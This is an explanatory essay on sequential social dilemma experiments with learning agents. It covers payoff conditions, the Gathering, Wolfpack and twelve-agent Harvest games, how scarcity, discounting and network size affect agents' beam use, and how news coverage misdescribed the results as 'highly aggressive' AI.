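# What sequential social dilemma experiments reveal about conflict among learning agents

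## Social dilemmas, learning agents and shared resources

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly, yet all are better off if all cooperate. For example, when fishing crews share a bay, each crew earns more by catching more fish, but together they can empty the bay. Economists, psychologists and biologists have studied such situations for decades as small games in which every player makes a single choice. Since 2017, computer scientists have also studied them as sequential social dilemmas. These are simulated worlds in which software agents harvest fruit, clean a river or hunt over hundreds of small steps, and learn by trial and error which behaviour earns them reward. When they learn on their own, the agents often deplete the resource they share or attack one another over it. This conflict may emerge from the agents' incentives, but it may also be an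 artifact of how researchers designed the rewards, the worlds and the learning methods, in which case it reveals little about what keeps a shared resource intact.

### Greed, fear and the four payoffs

In the smallest social dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or to defect. If both cooperate, each receives R, the reward. If both defect, each receives P, the punishment. If only one cooperates, that player receives S, the sucker's payoff, and the defector receives T, the temptation. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, took over from older work four conditions that make such a game a social dilemma:

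- R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
- R > S: mutual cooperation beats being the only one to cooperate.
- 2R > T + S: cooperating together beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
- T > R (greed), or P > S (fear), or both.

The Prisoner's Dilemma satisfies all of them. In the version below, the row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
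|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Row player defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here R is 3, P is 1, S is 0 and T is 4. Whatever the column player does, the row player earns one point more by defecting, getting 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. The same holds for the column player, so both defect and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating.

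In Chicken, players have reason to defect out of greed but not fear. Exploiting a cooperator brings a higher reward than cooperating, but mutual defection is the worst outcome, so a player who faces a defector does better to give way. In Stag Hunt, the only reason to defect is fear that the other player will, because cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator.

*Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* uses "greed" and "fear" as technical terms for differences between payoffs (T minus R and P minus S, respectively), and expressly not for anything the players feel. The distinction between greed and fear matters in practice because a rule that removes the profit from exploiting others does nothing in a Stag Hunt, where there is no such profit.

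The conditions apply to each player separately, and players need not be equal. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two prisoners, one of whom has a prior conviction that adds five years to every possible sentence. Both still face a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the previously convicted prisoner's best outcome, five years, is worse than the other's worst, three years. Nobody could therefore tell who had defected by checking who got the shorter sentence.

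### Agents that learn over many steps

Real cooperation takes time and comes in degrees, and each party sees only part of what is happening, including what the others have begun to do. A payoff table leaves this out because it treats cooperation as a single choice. Researchers therefore use a Markov game, a model in which several agents act at once, their joint actions change the state of the world, and each receives its own reward. In the games of Leibo and colleagues, an agent sees a window of coloured grid squares around itself and has eight possible actions: moving in four directions, turning left or right, standing still and firing a beam. An episode lasts 1,000 time steps.

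The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what it observes into actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of discounted rewards,

V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …],

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the future counts. At the common value of 0.99, an apple 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 of an apple now. At 0.9 it is worth less than a ten-thousandth, and an agent that discounts so steeply has almost nothing to gain from leaving fruit on the tree.

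Many of these experiments use a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes takes a random one to explore. Training shifts the estimate for the chosen action toward the reward the agent received plus a discounted estimate of later reward.

Most of the agents are also independent learners, meaning that each improves its own policy from its own reward and treats the others as part of the environment. Because the others are learning too, the environment seems to each agent to keep changing. Leibo and colleagues describe this as a kind of bounded rationality, since the agents do not reason about one another's learning. An agent can learn that apples disappear quickly when a rival is near, but it cannot work out that its own restraint might teach the rival to show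 restraint later.

### What makes a simulated world a social dilemma

Leibo and colleagues define a sequential social dilemma as a Markov game together with two sets of policies that do not overlap, one labelled cooperative and the other defecting. The combination qualifies if, from at least some starting states, the long-run payoffs of these policies against one another satisfy the four conditions above. To sort the policies, the researcher picks a measurable behaviour, such as how often an agent fires its beam, and two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperative, those above the upper one count as defecting, and those in between belong to neither set.

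Researchers estimate the payoffs by simulation. They draw trained policies from the two sets, have them play each other in every combination, and average the rewards over enough games for the results to stabilize. This gives an empirical payoff matrix with the same form as the table for the Prisoner's Dilemma.

*Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (Yasir, Howes and colleagues, 2024) describes a five-by-five grid world in which two agents earn 25 each by catching a stag together and 2 by picking a plant, while an agent that meets the stag alone loses 1. In the variant where the agents and the stag start in fixed places and the stag wanders at random, two cooperative policies earned about 15.3 each (R). A cooperator paired with a defector earned 0.5 (S), the row player's defector earned 2.02 against a cooperator (T), and two defectors earned just under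 2 each (P). These payoffs form a Stag Hunt, because R is far above T, which rules out greed as a motive to defect, and P is above S, which leaves fear. R was about 15 instead of 25 because the trained hunters did not always hunt, so the payoff matrix depends on the particular policies as well as the environment.

With more than two players, the matrix needs a dimension for each player and becomes unreadable. For larger groups, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) based their definition in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* on the Schelling diagram. The diagram has one curve for what an agent earns by cooperating and another for what it earns by defecting, both plotted against the number of *other* agents who cooperate. The vertical gap between the curves is what the agent would gain or lose by switching. In a social dilemma, an agent must earn more when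 everyone cooperates (the right-hand end of the cooperators' curve) than when everyone defects (the left-hand end of the defectors' curve) or when it cooperates alone (the left-hand end of the cooperators' curve). If the defectors' curve is higher at the left, agents have a reason to defect out of fear. If it is higher at the right, they have a reason to defect out of greed. If it is higher all the way across, the only stable outcome is that everyone defects.

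Two diagrams in *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of such worlds built for fast computation, show the difference between greed and fear as motives for defecting. In Clean Up, apples grow only if at least three agents clean a polluted river. The motive there is greed, because once enough others are cleaning, an agent earns more by staying among the apples. In Harvest: Open, apples grow back only where other apples remain nearby. An agent does best to hold back if everyone else does, but a single defector who takes the last apple in each patch ruins the harvest for the others. The motive there is fear, because once some agents defect, the others do better by joining them.

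These curves depend on how researchers choose the cooperating and defecting policies. Guo and colleagues took their cooperators from training runs in which all agents shared one reward, and their defectors from runs in which each agent had its own. Hughes and colleagues made cooperators for a similar harvesting game by blocking some agents from picking apples in sparse areas. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) compares agents that fire a beam at others with agents that do not. All three choices are legitimate, but a diagram about restraint in picking apples does not show whether agents benefit from fighting.

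### Shared resources and free riding

Harvest represents a common-pool resource, such as a fishery or a groundwater basin. It is hard to keep people from using such a resource, and each user's harvest leaves less for the others, so users are tempted to take too much. Clean Up represents a public good, which is also hard to keep people from using, but one person's use leaves no less for others. Because people benefit whether or not they contribute, they are tempted to contribute too little. Clean Up also includes a common-pool resource, since the clean river is a public good but each apple can be eaten only once.

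Suppose an apple is worth 1 to whoever picks it, but picking it reduces regrowth by 3 apples for a group of twelve. The picker bears a twelfth of that loss, 0.25, and so gains 0.75 overall. Everyone else in the group has the same incentive to pick. Perolat and colleagues point out that one agent who recognizes the problem cannot prevent overuse by holding back alone, but that human communities often manage to prevent it, a finding associated with the political scientist Elinor Ostrom.

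One common remedy is a sanction, a penalty for breaking a rule or norm. But sanctions make possible a second kind of free riding. Ordinary, or first-order, free riders enjoy a shared good without contributing to it or limiting their use of it. Second-order free riders enjoy the cooperation that sanctions produce but leave the burden of sanctioning to others. For example, someone who never overfishes but also never confronts a poacher is a first-order cooperator and a second-order free rider.

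The beam in the harvesting game of Perolat and colleagues has some of this structure. Tagging another agent removes it for 25 steps and earns the tagger nothing directly, while chasing and aiming take time away from picking apples. If the target was overharvesting, everyone still in the game benefits. But the tagger also gets a chance at the apples the target would have taken, so a shot can be enforcement or rivalry, and researchers cannot tell which by counting shots.

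### Three meanings of "artifact"

Critics who call the conflict in these worlds an artifact can be making any of three claims, and answering each would require different evidence.

Agents may attack because the designer rewarded them for it, as a shooting game awards points for hits. Anyone can check this by reading the reward function. Leibo and colleagues and Perolat and colleagues gave players no reward for tagging. This explanation fails if attacks earn nothing in themselves and die away once there is nothing left to compete for. However, an intrinsic reward, a term the designer adds to an agent's own objective, can again reward attacks directly. For example, an agent designed to be averse to earning less than others gains as soon as a fine reduces the earnings of a rival that has more.

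Even when attacks earn no direct reward, the designer has still chosen to give agents a beam and set how long a hit removes its target and how fast the apples grow. These settings can make aggression increase an agent's reward, and the agents then learn to attack. Conflict can therefore be both a response to incentives and an artifact of the design, because the designer created the incentives. How special those incentives are remains in dispute. The claim that conflict is an artifact would be weaker if conflict appeared across a wide range of settings, rose and fell with scarcity in a regular way, and occurred in worlds built for other purposes. It would be stronger if conflict required a narrow range of settings or disappeared once agents had options that people normally have. Perolat and colleagues concede that their agents cannot bargain, build consensus or appeal to local officials.

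Conflict among learning agents may be an artifact of the learning method, which may fail to find cooperation that the payoffs allow. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) calls overexploitation and persistent conflict "a common failure mode of decentralized learning", but this phrase leaves open whether the learning or the payoffs cause the failure. Researchers can test this by holding the payoffs fixed and changing the learner.

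In three of the eight stag-hunting worlds that Yasir and colleagues tested, all with a randomly moving stag, independent learners settled on picking plants. When the same kind of agents first trained with no reward for plants and then returned to the original rewards, they kept hunting together often enough to earn far more. This shows that cooperation was possible under the original rewards. A single controller that moved both agents and maximised their combined reward also did poorly in the same three worlds, even though it had no conflict of interest. This suggests that, at least in those worlds, much of the failure was a failure to learn.

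In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) placed 900 agents on a grid, where each played a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours and a single network chose every agent's moves. With the payoffs fixed, more random exploration during training led to less cooperation afterwards, even though every trained population was tested at the same low level of randomness. Giving the network information about training progress and the current level of exploration largely prevented the decline. However, when Weng and Lee split the agents among ten separate networks, cooperation was much lower from the start, so the high cooperation under a single network may be partly due to the learning method.

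There is less reason to blame the learning method for conflict if quite different algorithms end in the same conflict, or if the same learner behaves well once its incentives change. In the harvesting game of Perolat and colleagues, a lone agent learned to leave enough apples for them to regrow, which shows that the method can handle delayed losses when they all fall on the agent that causes them. In Clean Up, the agents of Guo and colleagues earned nothing when each learned from its own reward, but with the same algorithm they earned a group return of about 970 when they all shared a single reward.

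## The Gathering and Wolfpack experiments

Research on sequential social dilemmas started from two small games that Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, presented in February 2017. In Gathering, two agents pick apples and can knock each other out of play by firing. In Wolfpack, two agents hunt a third and earn more by catching it together. The researchers trained agents on both games under many settings and recorded how often they fired at each other or hunted alone. They wanted to know what social effects appear when each agent follows a given learning rule, and did not address what an agent ought to do.

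### Rules, learners and measurements

In Gathering, an agent receives a reward of 1 for each apple it picks, and the apple grows back after a fixed number of steps. A longer regrowth time makes apples scarcer. Either agent can fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the target from the game for a set time. A hit changes neither agent's reward, so the only benefit of removing the other agent is time alone with the apples. Every apple grows back on schedule however fast the agents pick, so they cannot permanently deplete the supply.

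In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey through a world with obstacles. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance, the capture radius, receives a reward. Each wolf earns more when both are within the radius than a wolf earns for capturing the prey alone. The rationale is that a lone wolf may lose the carcass to scavengers, while a pair can protect it. The game doesn't include scavengers, and the designer sets both rewards directly. Wolves cannot attack each other. A wolf defects by catching the prey without its partner, which then gets nothing.

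Each agent had its own deep Q-network, with two hidden layers of 32 units by default. A fully connected network of that shape has about 34,000 adjustable weights, which is very small even for 2017. The agents acted entirely at random at first, and the share of random actions then fell steadily to one in ten. Training in Gathering lasted 40 million steps, or 40,000 episodes. In TechCentral's *When our robot overlords arrive, will they decide to kill us*, a reprint of a Bloomberg report, Leibo explained that the agents had no short-term memory and so could not infer anything about each other's intent.

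The researchers varied the regrowth time and the length of the time-out in Gathering, and the capture radius and the bonus for a joint capture in Wolfpack. In Gathering, they measured aggression as the number of times an agent fired divided by the number of steps in which both agents were in play, because an agent has nobody to shoot at while its rival is out. In Wolfpack, they took the average number of wolves within the radius at each capture and subtracted it from two. The result is 0 if the wolves make every capture together and 1 if they make every capture alone.

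### Scarcity and the value of a shot

Agents in Gathering learned to fire more often where apples were scarcer or time-outs were longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When further training changed how often an agent fired, the rate almost always rose.

An example with invented numbers shows why this happens. Suppose apples appear at a rate of r per step and one agent can pick at most c = 0.5 per step. Two agents sharing the apples each get min(c, r/2) per step, while an agent alone gets min(c, r). Suppose also that an agent needs 6 steps to aim and land both hits, picks no apples during those steps, and then has no rival for 25 steps.

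At r = 0.4, sharing gives each agent 0.2 apples per step. The shooter gives up 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 apples while it aims. It then picks 0.4 per step instead of 0.2 for 25 steps, which earns it 5 extra apples, a net gain of 3.8. At r = 1, both agents are already picking 0.5 per step, which is as fast as they can. The shooter loses 3 apples while it aims and gains nothing afterward, because it has no time to pick the extra apples left by removing its rival.

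The table gives the shooter's net gain in apples for these and some other values.

| Apples per step (r) | 5-step time-out | 25-step time-out | 100-step time-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.2 | +3.8 | +18.8 |
| 0.7 | −1.35 | +1.65 | +12.9 |
| 1.0 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

Leibo and colleagues call the length of the time-out the "conflict-cost". The time-out harms the agent that gets hit but benefits the shooter by removing its rival, so longer time-outs produce more shooting.

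The same invented numbers also yield a social dilemma over 31 steps, enough time for one spell of aiming and one time-out. At r = 0.7, two peaceful agents each pick 0.35 apples per step and end with 10.85 (R). A shooter that faces a peaceful agent picks nothing for 6 steps and then 0.5 per step for 25, for a total of 12.5 (T). Its target picks 0.5 per step for the first 6 steps and then nothing, for a total of 3 (S). If both shoot and each wins the duel half the time, they average 6.25 (P). This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, since T > R > P > S. At r = 1, R rises to 15.5 and the other payoffs don't change. An agent then has no reason to shoot first, but it still does better to shoot back at a shooter than to keep picking, so the game becomes a Stag Hunt.

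Leibo and colleagues explain the fear in Gathering by noting that two aggressive agents tend to take turns tagging each other, which gives each some time alone with the apples. An agent that never fires at an aggressive rival never gets that time.

Firing is an imperfect measure of aggression. It counts misses as well as hits, and it does not distinguish an agent firing to keep the apples for itself from one firing to avoid being tagged. Random exploration also adds some shots. With one random action in ten and eight possible actions, an agent fires at random on about one step in 80. Scarcity might also raise the count because an agent waiting for an apple to grow back loses nothing by firing. Some of the extra shots when apples are scarce may therefore serve no purpose, and a count of successful tags would have helped to separate them from the rest.

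Still, later work gives some support to the measure. In *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018) rewarded some Gathering agents only for their own apples and others partly for the other agent's apples too. They then trained a second network to tell the two kinds apart from a few dozen frames of play, which it did with high accuracy, mainly from how often an agent fired. Beam use thus tracks differences in what agents are rewarded for, at least when the differences are that large.

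The Wolfpack results were also as expected. With a larger bonus for joint captures or a larger capture radius, more wolves were present at each capture. The bonus's effect is convincing, but part of the radius's effect comes from how the researchers measured cooperation. With a wider radius, a more distant wolf counts as a partner even if neither wolf has changed its path.

The wolves learned two ways of cooperating. In some cases they first found each other and then hunted as a pair. In others, one wolf found the prey and waited beside it until its partner arrived. Both would count as "cooperate" in a payoff table, but they require different skills and would probably not combine well, since a wolf that waits by the prey is of little use to one that looks for its partner first.

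### Larger networks, patience and experience

Leibo and colleagues then changed the agents, comparing two discount factors, two network sizes, and two sizes for the store of past experience from which an agent learns.

| Change to the agents | Firing in Gathering | Lone captures in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Larger network | More | Fewer |
| Higher discount factor (more weight on later rewards) | More | More |
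| Larger store of experience | Less | Fewer |

Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain that in each game, the behaviour requiring more coordination is harder to learn, and larger networks were better at learning it. In Gathering, a peaceful agent can collect apples with little regard to where its rival is, while an aggressive one has to track its rival and line up a shot. In Wolfpack, a lone hunter can ignore its partner, while a cooperative wolf has to take account of its partner's movements.

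This explanation fits the reversal and rules out the simpler idea that a larger network makes an agent more selfish. But the evidence for it is indirect, because the researchers inferred how difficult each behaviour is from what it requires. They did not measure, for example, how long a network of each size takes to learn to hit a moving target.

The reversal is also the basis for the paper's main argument for studying simulated worlds. Both games contain a Prisoner's Dilemma, so a researcher who wrote down only the payoffs would treat them as the same situation and predict the same behaviour. The agents' behaviour differs because of how they have to carry out their choices, which the four numbers in a payoff table cannot represent.

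The effect of the discount factor in Gathering is easier to explain. An agent that shoots loses apples now and gains apples later, so shooting is worthwhile only if the agent gives later rewards enough weight. In the illustration with r = 0.4 and a 25-step time-out, with a discount factor of 0.99, the loss is about 1.2 apples and the gain falls from 5 to about 4.2. At 0.9, the loss and the gain are nearly equal, at 0.94 and 0.99. At 0.85, the loss is 0.83 and the gain only 0.49, so the agent does better not to shoot. Leibo and colleagues also found that where apples were very abundant, even agents with high discount factors did not learn to attack, because they had nothing to gain from it.

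The effect of patience is more surprising in Wolfpack. Waiting for a partner means giving up a small reward now for a larger one later, which ought to suit a patient agent. Leibo and colleagues offer no explanation. Rewards far in the future may be more difficult to estimate, and this could hamper the harder behaviour more, but the experiment does not test this.

That patient agents are more hostile is surprising in light of the theory of repeated games, where patience usually helps cooperation. The same holds for some learning agents. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a simple learner that plays against a copy of itself and sees what both players did in the previous round. They proved that such learners can move from constant defection to a strategy known as Pavlov, or win-stay, lose-shift. A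 player using it cooperates if both players made the same move last time and defects if they made different ones. The proof requires optimistic starting estimates and limited exploration, and the strategy can last only if the discount factor γ is high enough:

γ > (T − R) / (R − P).

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is (4 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 0.5. A player that defects against Pavlov gains 1 point at once. In the next round both players defect, so it earns 2 points less than it would have by cooperating throughout, and then both return to cooperating. A player that values the next round more than half as much as the present one is therefore worse off defecting.

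Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, derived conditions of this kind for several other situations. In one, agents see only the state of their environment, not each other's past behaviour. Cooperating costs c and gives the other player a benefit of b_A when the environment is good, but only b_B when it is degraded. A single defection degrades the environment for the next round, and mutual cooperation restores it. Constant cooperation is then stable if γ > c/(b_A − b_B). Patience helps because a defector faces the degraded environment in the next round.

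Gathering lacked both of these checks. Its agents could not remember who had attacked them, and the apples grew back at the same rate whatever the agents did. The main consequence of an attack was a quiet period in which the attacker had the apples to itself. Giving more weight to the future favors behavior that is rewarded later, so in Gathering it made attacks more attractive.

The store of past experience held either 100,000 or a million steps, and the larger store reduced defection in both games. According to Leibo and colleagues, an agent with more experience of its rival gets better at dodging, and dodging benefits more from practice than aiming does. In Wolfpack, more experience gives wolves more chance to learn to coordinate. Another possible explanation is that the larger store holds more outdated experience. Wang and colleagues point out that stored experience goes out of date when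 the other agent is also learning. A million steps reach back over 1,000 episodes, to a time when the rival may have behaved quite differently. An agent that learns from old encounters may be slower to discover how to attack the rival it now faces.

Whichever explanation is right, changing the size of an agent's memory store or network does not change the game's payoffs, but it does change how often the agent fires. The amount of conflict in Gathering therefore depends partly on the learning method, even though the incentives determine whether agents have a reason to fight.

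### How the researchers built the payoff matrices

To build the payoff matrices for Gathering, Leibo and colleagues took cooperators from worlds with many apples and short time-outs, and defectors from worlds with few apples and long time-outs. They then played these policies against each other at each combination of settings. Most of the settings that qualified as social dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas. For Wolfpack, where the cooperators came from worlds with a large radius and bonus, they found Prisoner's Dilemmas, Stag Hunts and games of Chicken, as well as some settings that were not social dilemmas.

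The weakness of this method is that cooperators and defectors differ in more than their willingness to shoot. A policy trained in a rich world has had little practice at dodging or at competing for the last apple. It will do badly against a practised shooter in a poor world, partly because of inexperience and partly because of restraint. The payoff S may therefore be lower, and T higher, than if the cooperator knew the poor world well and chose not to fire.

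Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by training both sorts of agent in the same world, with a regrowth time of 40 steps and a time-out of 20. To make them differ, they changed the reward that each agent learned from:

r′ᵢ = rᵢ + a × rⱼ,

where rᵢ is the agent's own reward, rⱼ is the other agent's, and a is the weight it gives to the other. Defectors had a weight of 0 and cooperators a weight of 0.5, so that a cooperator valued an apple for its rival at half an apple for itself. By mixing the two policies in different proportions, Wang and colleagues also produced a range of intermediate ones. An agent earned more by being less cooperative toward a given partner, but the pair earned more when both were more cooperative. They concluded that Gathering is indeed a Prisoner's Dilemma. Because they reached the same classification by a different route, it is unlikely to be a mere by-product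 of how Leibo and colleagues chose their policies.

The exact payoffs are less reliable, because agents that learn together adapt to each other and may do poorly against agents they didn't train with. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) measures this effect by running the same training several times and then pairing agents from different runs. In a laser tag game where each successful tag earned a point, these pairings reduced agents' reward by 34% to 72%, depending on the map. In a version of Gathering without tagging, the reduction was only 0.3%.

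Each time Leibo and colleagues paired a cooperator with a defector, they used two policies that had not trained together. If the laser tag result carries over, the payoffs for two peaceful agents should be fairly reliable, because picking apples hardly depends on who the other agent is. Payoffs that depend on aiming and dodging could be quite inaccurate. A shooter that has learned to anticipate one rival's movements may fail to anticipate another's. This would make T too low and could partly cancel the error from the cooperators' inexperience.

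### "Highly aggressive" AI

Leibo and colleagues' main conclusion was that conflict can emerge from competition over scarce resources and is less likely when resources are plentiful. News coverage instead turned this into a story about the character of AI. ScienceAlert reported that when DeepMind "feels like it's about to lose", it turns to "highly aggressive" strategies, and opened with Skynet, the murderous computer system of the *Terminator* films. HuffPost UK's *Google's New AI Becomes 'Highly Aggressive' To Get What It Wants* presented the experiment as an insight into the "psychology" of selfish machines and linked it to warnings that AI might threaten human existence. Bloomberg's report, which IoT World Today also ran as *Google DeepMind Researches Why Robots Kill or Cooperate* (2017), opened by asking whether "our robot overlords" would kill us, but later gave Leibo's own view that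 the outcome depends strongly on the environment.

The phrase "highly aggressive" does come from the paper, but there it describes policies that fire often. An agent in Gathering cannot feel that it is about to lose, both because it is a small neural network and because its reward counts only its own apples, so it has no contest to win or lose. "More intelligent" agents, another common phrase in the coverage, were agents with more units in their hidden layers. The researchers gave reporters some encouragement to use this phrase by writing that the number of units might be interpreted as "cognitive capacity".

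Several reports also got the experiment wrong. ScienceAlert described agents that picked apples peacefully until the apples began to dwindle, then turned on each other. Engadget's *DeepMind is using games to test AI aggression and cooperation* gave much the same account, although it clearly explained why aiming is harder to learn than picking apples. In the experiment, the apple supply did not dwindle during a game. The regrowth time was a fixed setting, and the researchers compared agents that had trained under different settings. They found that agents trained where apples were scarce fired more than agents trained where apples were plentiful.

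DeepMind's own announcement, *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), may have contributed to the mistake. It says that "as the number of apples is reduced", agents learn that it may be better to tag each other, which a reader could easily take to describe a single game. The announcement was also bolder than the paper in likening the trained agents to *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational person of economic theory, and in suggesting that such models could be used to test economic or traffic policies. In the paper, the same researchers compared their learning method to the way animals form habits, and limited the model to the part of cooperation that comes from habit rather than conscious deliberation.

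The technology writer Mike Loukides raised a more serious objection, that the shooting is an artifact of the game. In *Artificial intelligence* (2017), he argued that we learn "nothing at all" from the experiment, because agents in a game that allows shooting will shoot, and anyone who does not want them to should not give them guns.

The beam alone does not explain why the agents shoot. They had the same beam in every version of Gathering but used it much less where there was little to gain. Some kinds of policy do not use it at all. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026), language models wrote programs to play Gathering, and some of these programs divided the apples into territories and never fired, while others had elaborate combat routines. Loukides himself expected a computer to shoot only when shooting is part of an efficient strategy. The Gathering experiment supports this and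 also shows which conditions make shooting efficient and which learners discover that it is.

A later version of Gathering had a real fault in its rules. Two agents could tag each other in the same step and so keep each other permanently out of play, with no reward for either. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) treats this as an error and removes it. The aggression that Leibo and colleagues observed is different, because the agent that fires benefits from it.

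Loukides has a stronger case about where the dilemma comes from. Without the beam, Gathering would contain hardly any conflict. The apples grow back at a fixed rate, so the worst either agent could do to the other would be to reach an apple first. The designers added the means of serious harm, so Gathering can show that agents with no preference for aggression will learn it when it increases their reward, but not how often aggression is rewarded in situations that weren't designed to allow it. Removing the beam does not always remove the dilemma, however. When Perolat and colleagues took it out of their harvesting game, the agents exhausted the apples more often.

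## The commons harvesting experiment with twelve agents

In Gathering, the researchers set how scarce apples were, and the agents could not change it. Later in 2017, Perolat and colleagues at DeepMind, several of whom had also worked on Gathering, built a game in which the agents cause the scarcity themselves. Twelve agents share a map where apples grow back only near other apples, so a group that picks too fast destroys its own supply. Later work usually calls this game Harvest. The agents first depleted the apples, then restored the supply by attacking one another.

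### Why a stripped patch is lost

An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and each apple is worth 1 to the agent that picks it. An agent sees 20 squares ahead and 10 to either side. Its beam is five squares wide, and a single hit removes the target for 25 steps. As in Gathering, a hit changes neither agent's reward, and each agent has its own small deep Q-network. The discount factor is 0.99.

At every step, each empty apple site may grow a new apple, with a probability that depends on how many apples remain within a radius of 2 squares. If that probability is p, the expected wait is 1/p steps.

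| Apples within radius 2 | Chance of regrowth per step | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Forever |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 10 steps |

When agents thin a dense patch to one or two apples, the next apple takes ten times as long to appear. If they take the last apple, the patch stays bare until the map resets at the end of the episode.

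Suppose five apple sites form a plus sign, far from any other apples. Every site is within radius 2 of the other four, so under this rule the chance of regrowth at an empty site depends only on how many apples remain in the patch. The patch's expected growth is that chance multiplied by the number of empty sites.

| Apples standing | Empty sites | New apples per step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
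| 4 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 |

An agent that always leaves three apples standing collects about 100 apples in an episode. An agent that strips the patch collects five.

If an agent takes one of those three apples, it gains one apple immediately, but the patch needs about 33 steps to grow back to three. Left intact, the patch would have yielded 3.3 apples in that time. An agent with the patch to itself therefore ends up 2.3 apples worse off, while one that shares the yield equally with eleven others ends up 0.72 better off.

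### Four measures of how a group is doing

One agent's return is a poor measure of how the group is doing, so Perolat and colleagues introduced four measures that many later studies have adopted. In the formulas below, N is the number of agents, T the number of steps and Rᵢ the total reward of agent i. The researchers average each measure over episodes.

- **Efficiency**: U = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / T, the number of apples the group collects per step.
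- **Equality**: E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ), which is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. If twelve agents collect the same amount, E is 1. If one agent collects everything, E is 1/12, or about 0.08.
- **Sustainability**: S = (t₁ + t₂ + … + t_N) / N, where tᵢ is the average time step at which agent i collects its apples. Steady picking throughout an episode gives about 500. Steady picking that exhausts the map halfway through gives about 250.
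- **Peace**: P = (NT − total steps spent in time-out) / T, the average number of agents in play. With twelve agents, the maximum is 12.

Two of the measures, sustainability and peace, are narrower than their names. Sustainability depends on when agents pick apples, not how many they pick, so a group that gathers a few apples at regular intervals scores as well as one with a large, steady harvest. Peace falls only when a beam hits an agent, so a group whose members fired constantly and missed would get a perfect peace score.

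### From random play to collapse and recovery

Perolat and colleagues call the first phase of training "naïvety", and it lasted until about episode 900. The agents began by moving at random and picked apples only when they happened to step on them, so plenty remained to seed new ones. The group's efficiency at this stage was close to the highest it would reach. As training went on, the agents learned to head for dense patches. They also found no benefit in tagging and gave it up, so peace rose.

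The decline in tagging probably contributed to what followed. An agent that picks randomly among eight actions fires on one step in eight, and some of those shots hit, so random play kept some agents out of the game at any time. As the agents stopped firing, more of them harvested at once, and each had become better at it.

Each agent had learned to harvest faster, and from about episode 900 they stripped the map in every episode. The researchers call this phase "tragedy". In one recorded episode from it, the last apple was gone after about 500 steps. At the low point, the agents collected less than half as many apples per episode as they had when acting at random.

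Efficiency and sustainability began to recover at about episode 1,500, the start of the phase called "maturity". The agents had discovered that when apples are very scarce, tagging a rival keeps it from taking an apple they could collect themselves. They then learned to tag at progressively lower levels of scarcity. Peace fell steadily while the harvest grew, and efficiency and sustainability eventually rose slightly above their original levels. After 3,900 episodes, the apples lasted to the end of the episode.

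The harvest can recover while peace declines because each hit removes a harvester for 25 steps. As an invented example, suppose a map has 40 of the five-site patches described above, which together produce at most 4 apples per step. If each agent can pick 0.5 apples per step, twelve agents take 6 per step and eventually deplete the stock. If five agents are in time-out on average, the other seven take 3.5 per step, which the patches can replace. Keeping an average of five agents out requires 200 hits per episode, or one every five steps.

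Wu (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, attributes sustainability in Harvest to the exclusion of competitors rather than to voluntary restraint, because no agent in this process has to learn to leave apples alone. Agents tag for the same reason as in Gathering, and preserving the stock of apples is a side effect.

Tagging may have spread to times of greater abundance because a rival picking apples in Harvest slows a patch's regrowth even when the patch is well stocked. Removing the rival can therefore benefit an agent before apples run short, whereas in Gathering it was pointless when there were more apples than both agents could pick. Perolat and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the agents may simply have kept a habit they learned when apples were scarce.

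### Lone harvesters, disarmed groups and territories

Several other experiments help show what caused the collapse and the recovery. In one, a single agent trained alone on a small map. Its returns improved steadily, and it nearly learned the best route, which keeps the apples growing. The task did test restraint, because even one agent acting at random sometimes takes every apple on that map.

The comparison between one agent and twelve is imperfect, however, because the twelve played on a much larger map. The researchers had designed that map so that several agents could easily strip it but one could not, so running a lone agent there would have proved little. This design also makes the collapse unsurprising. The recovery is more informative because the researchers did not build it in.

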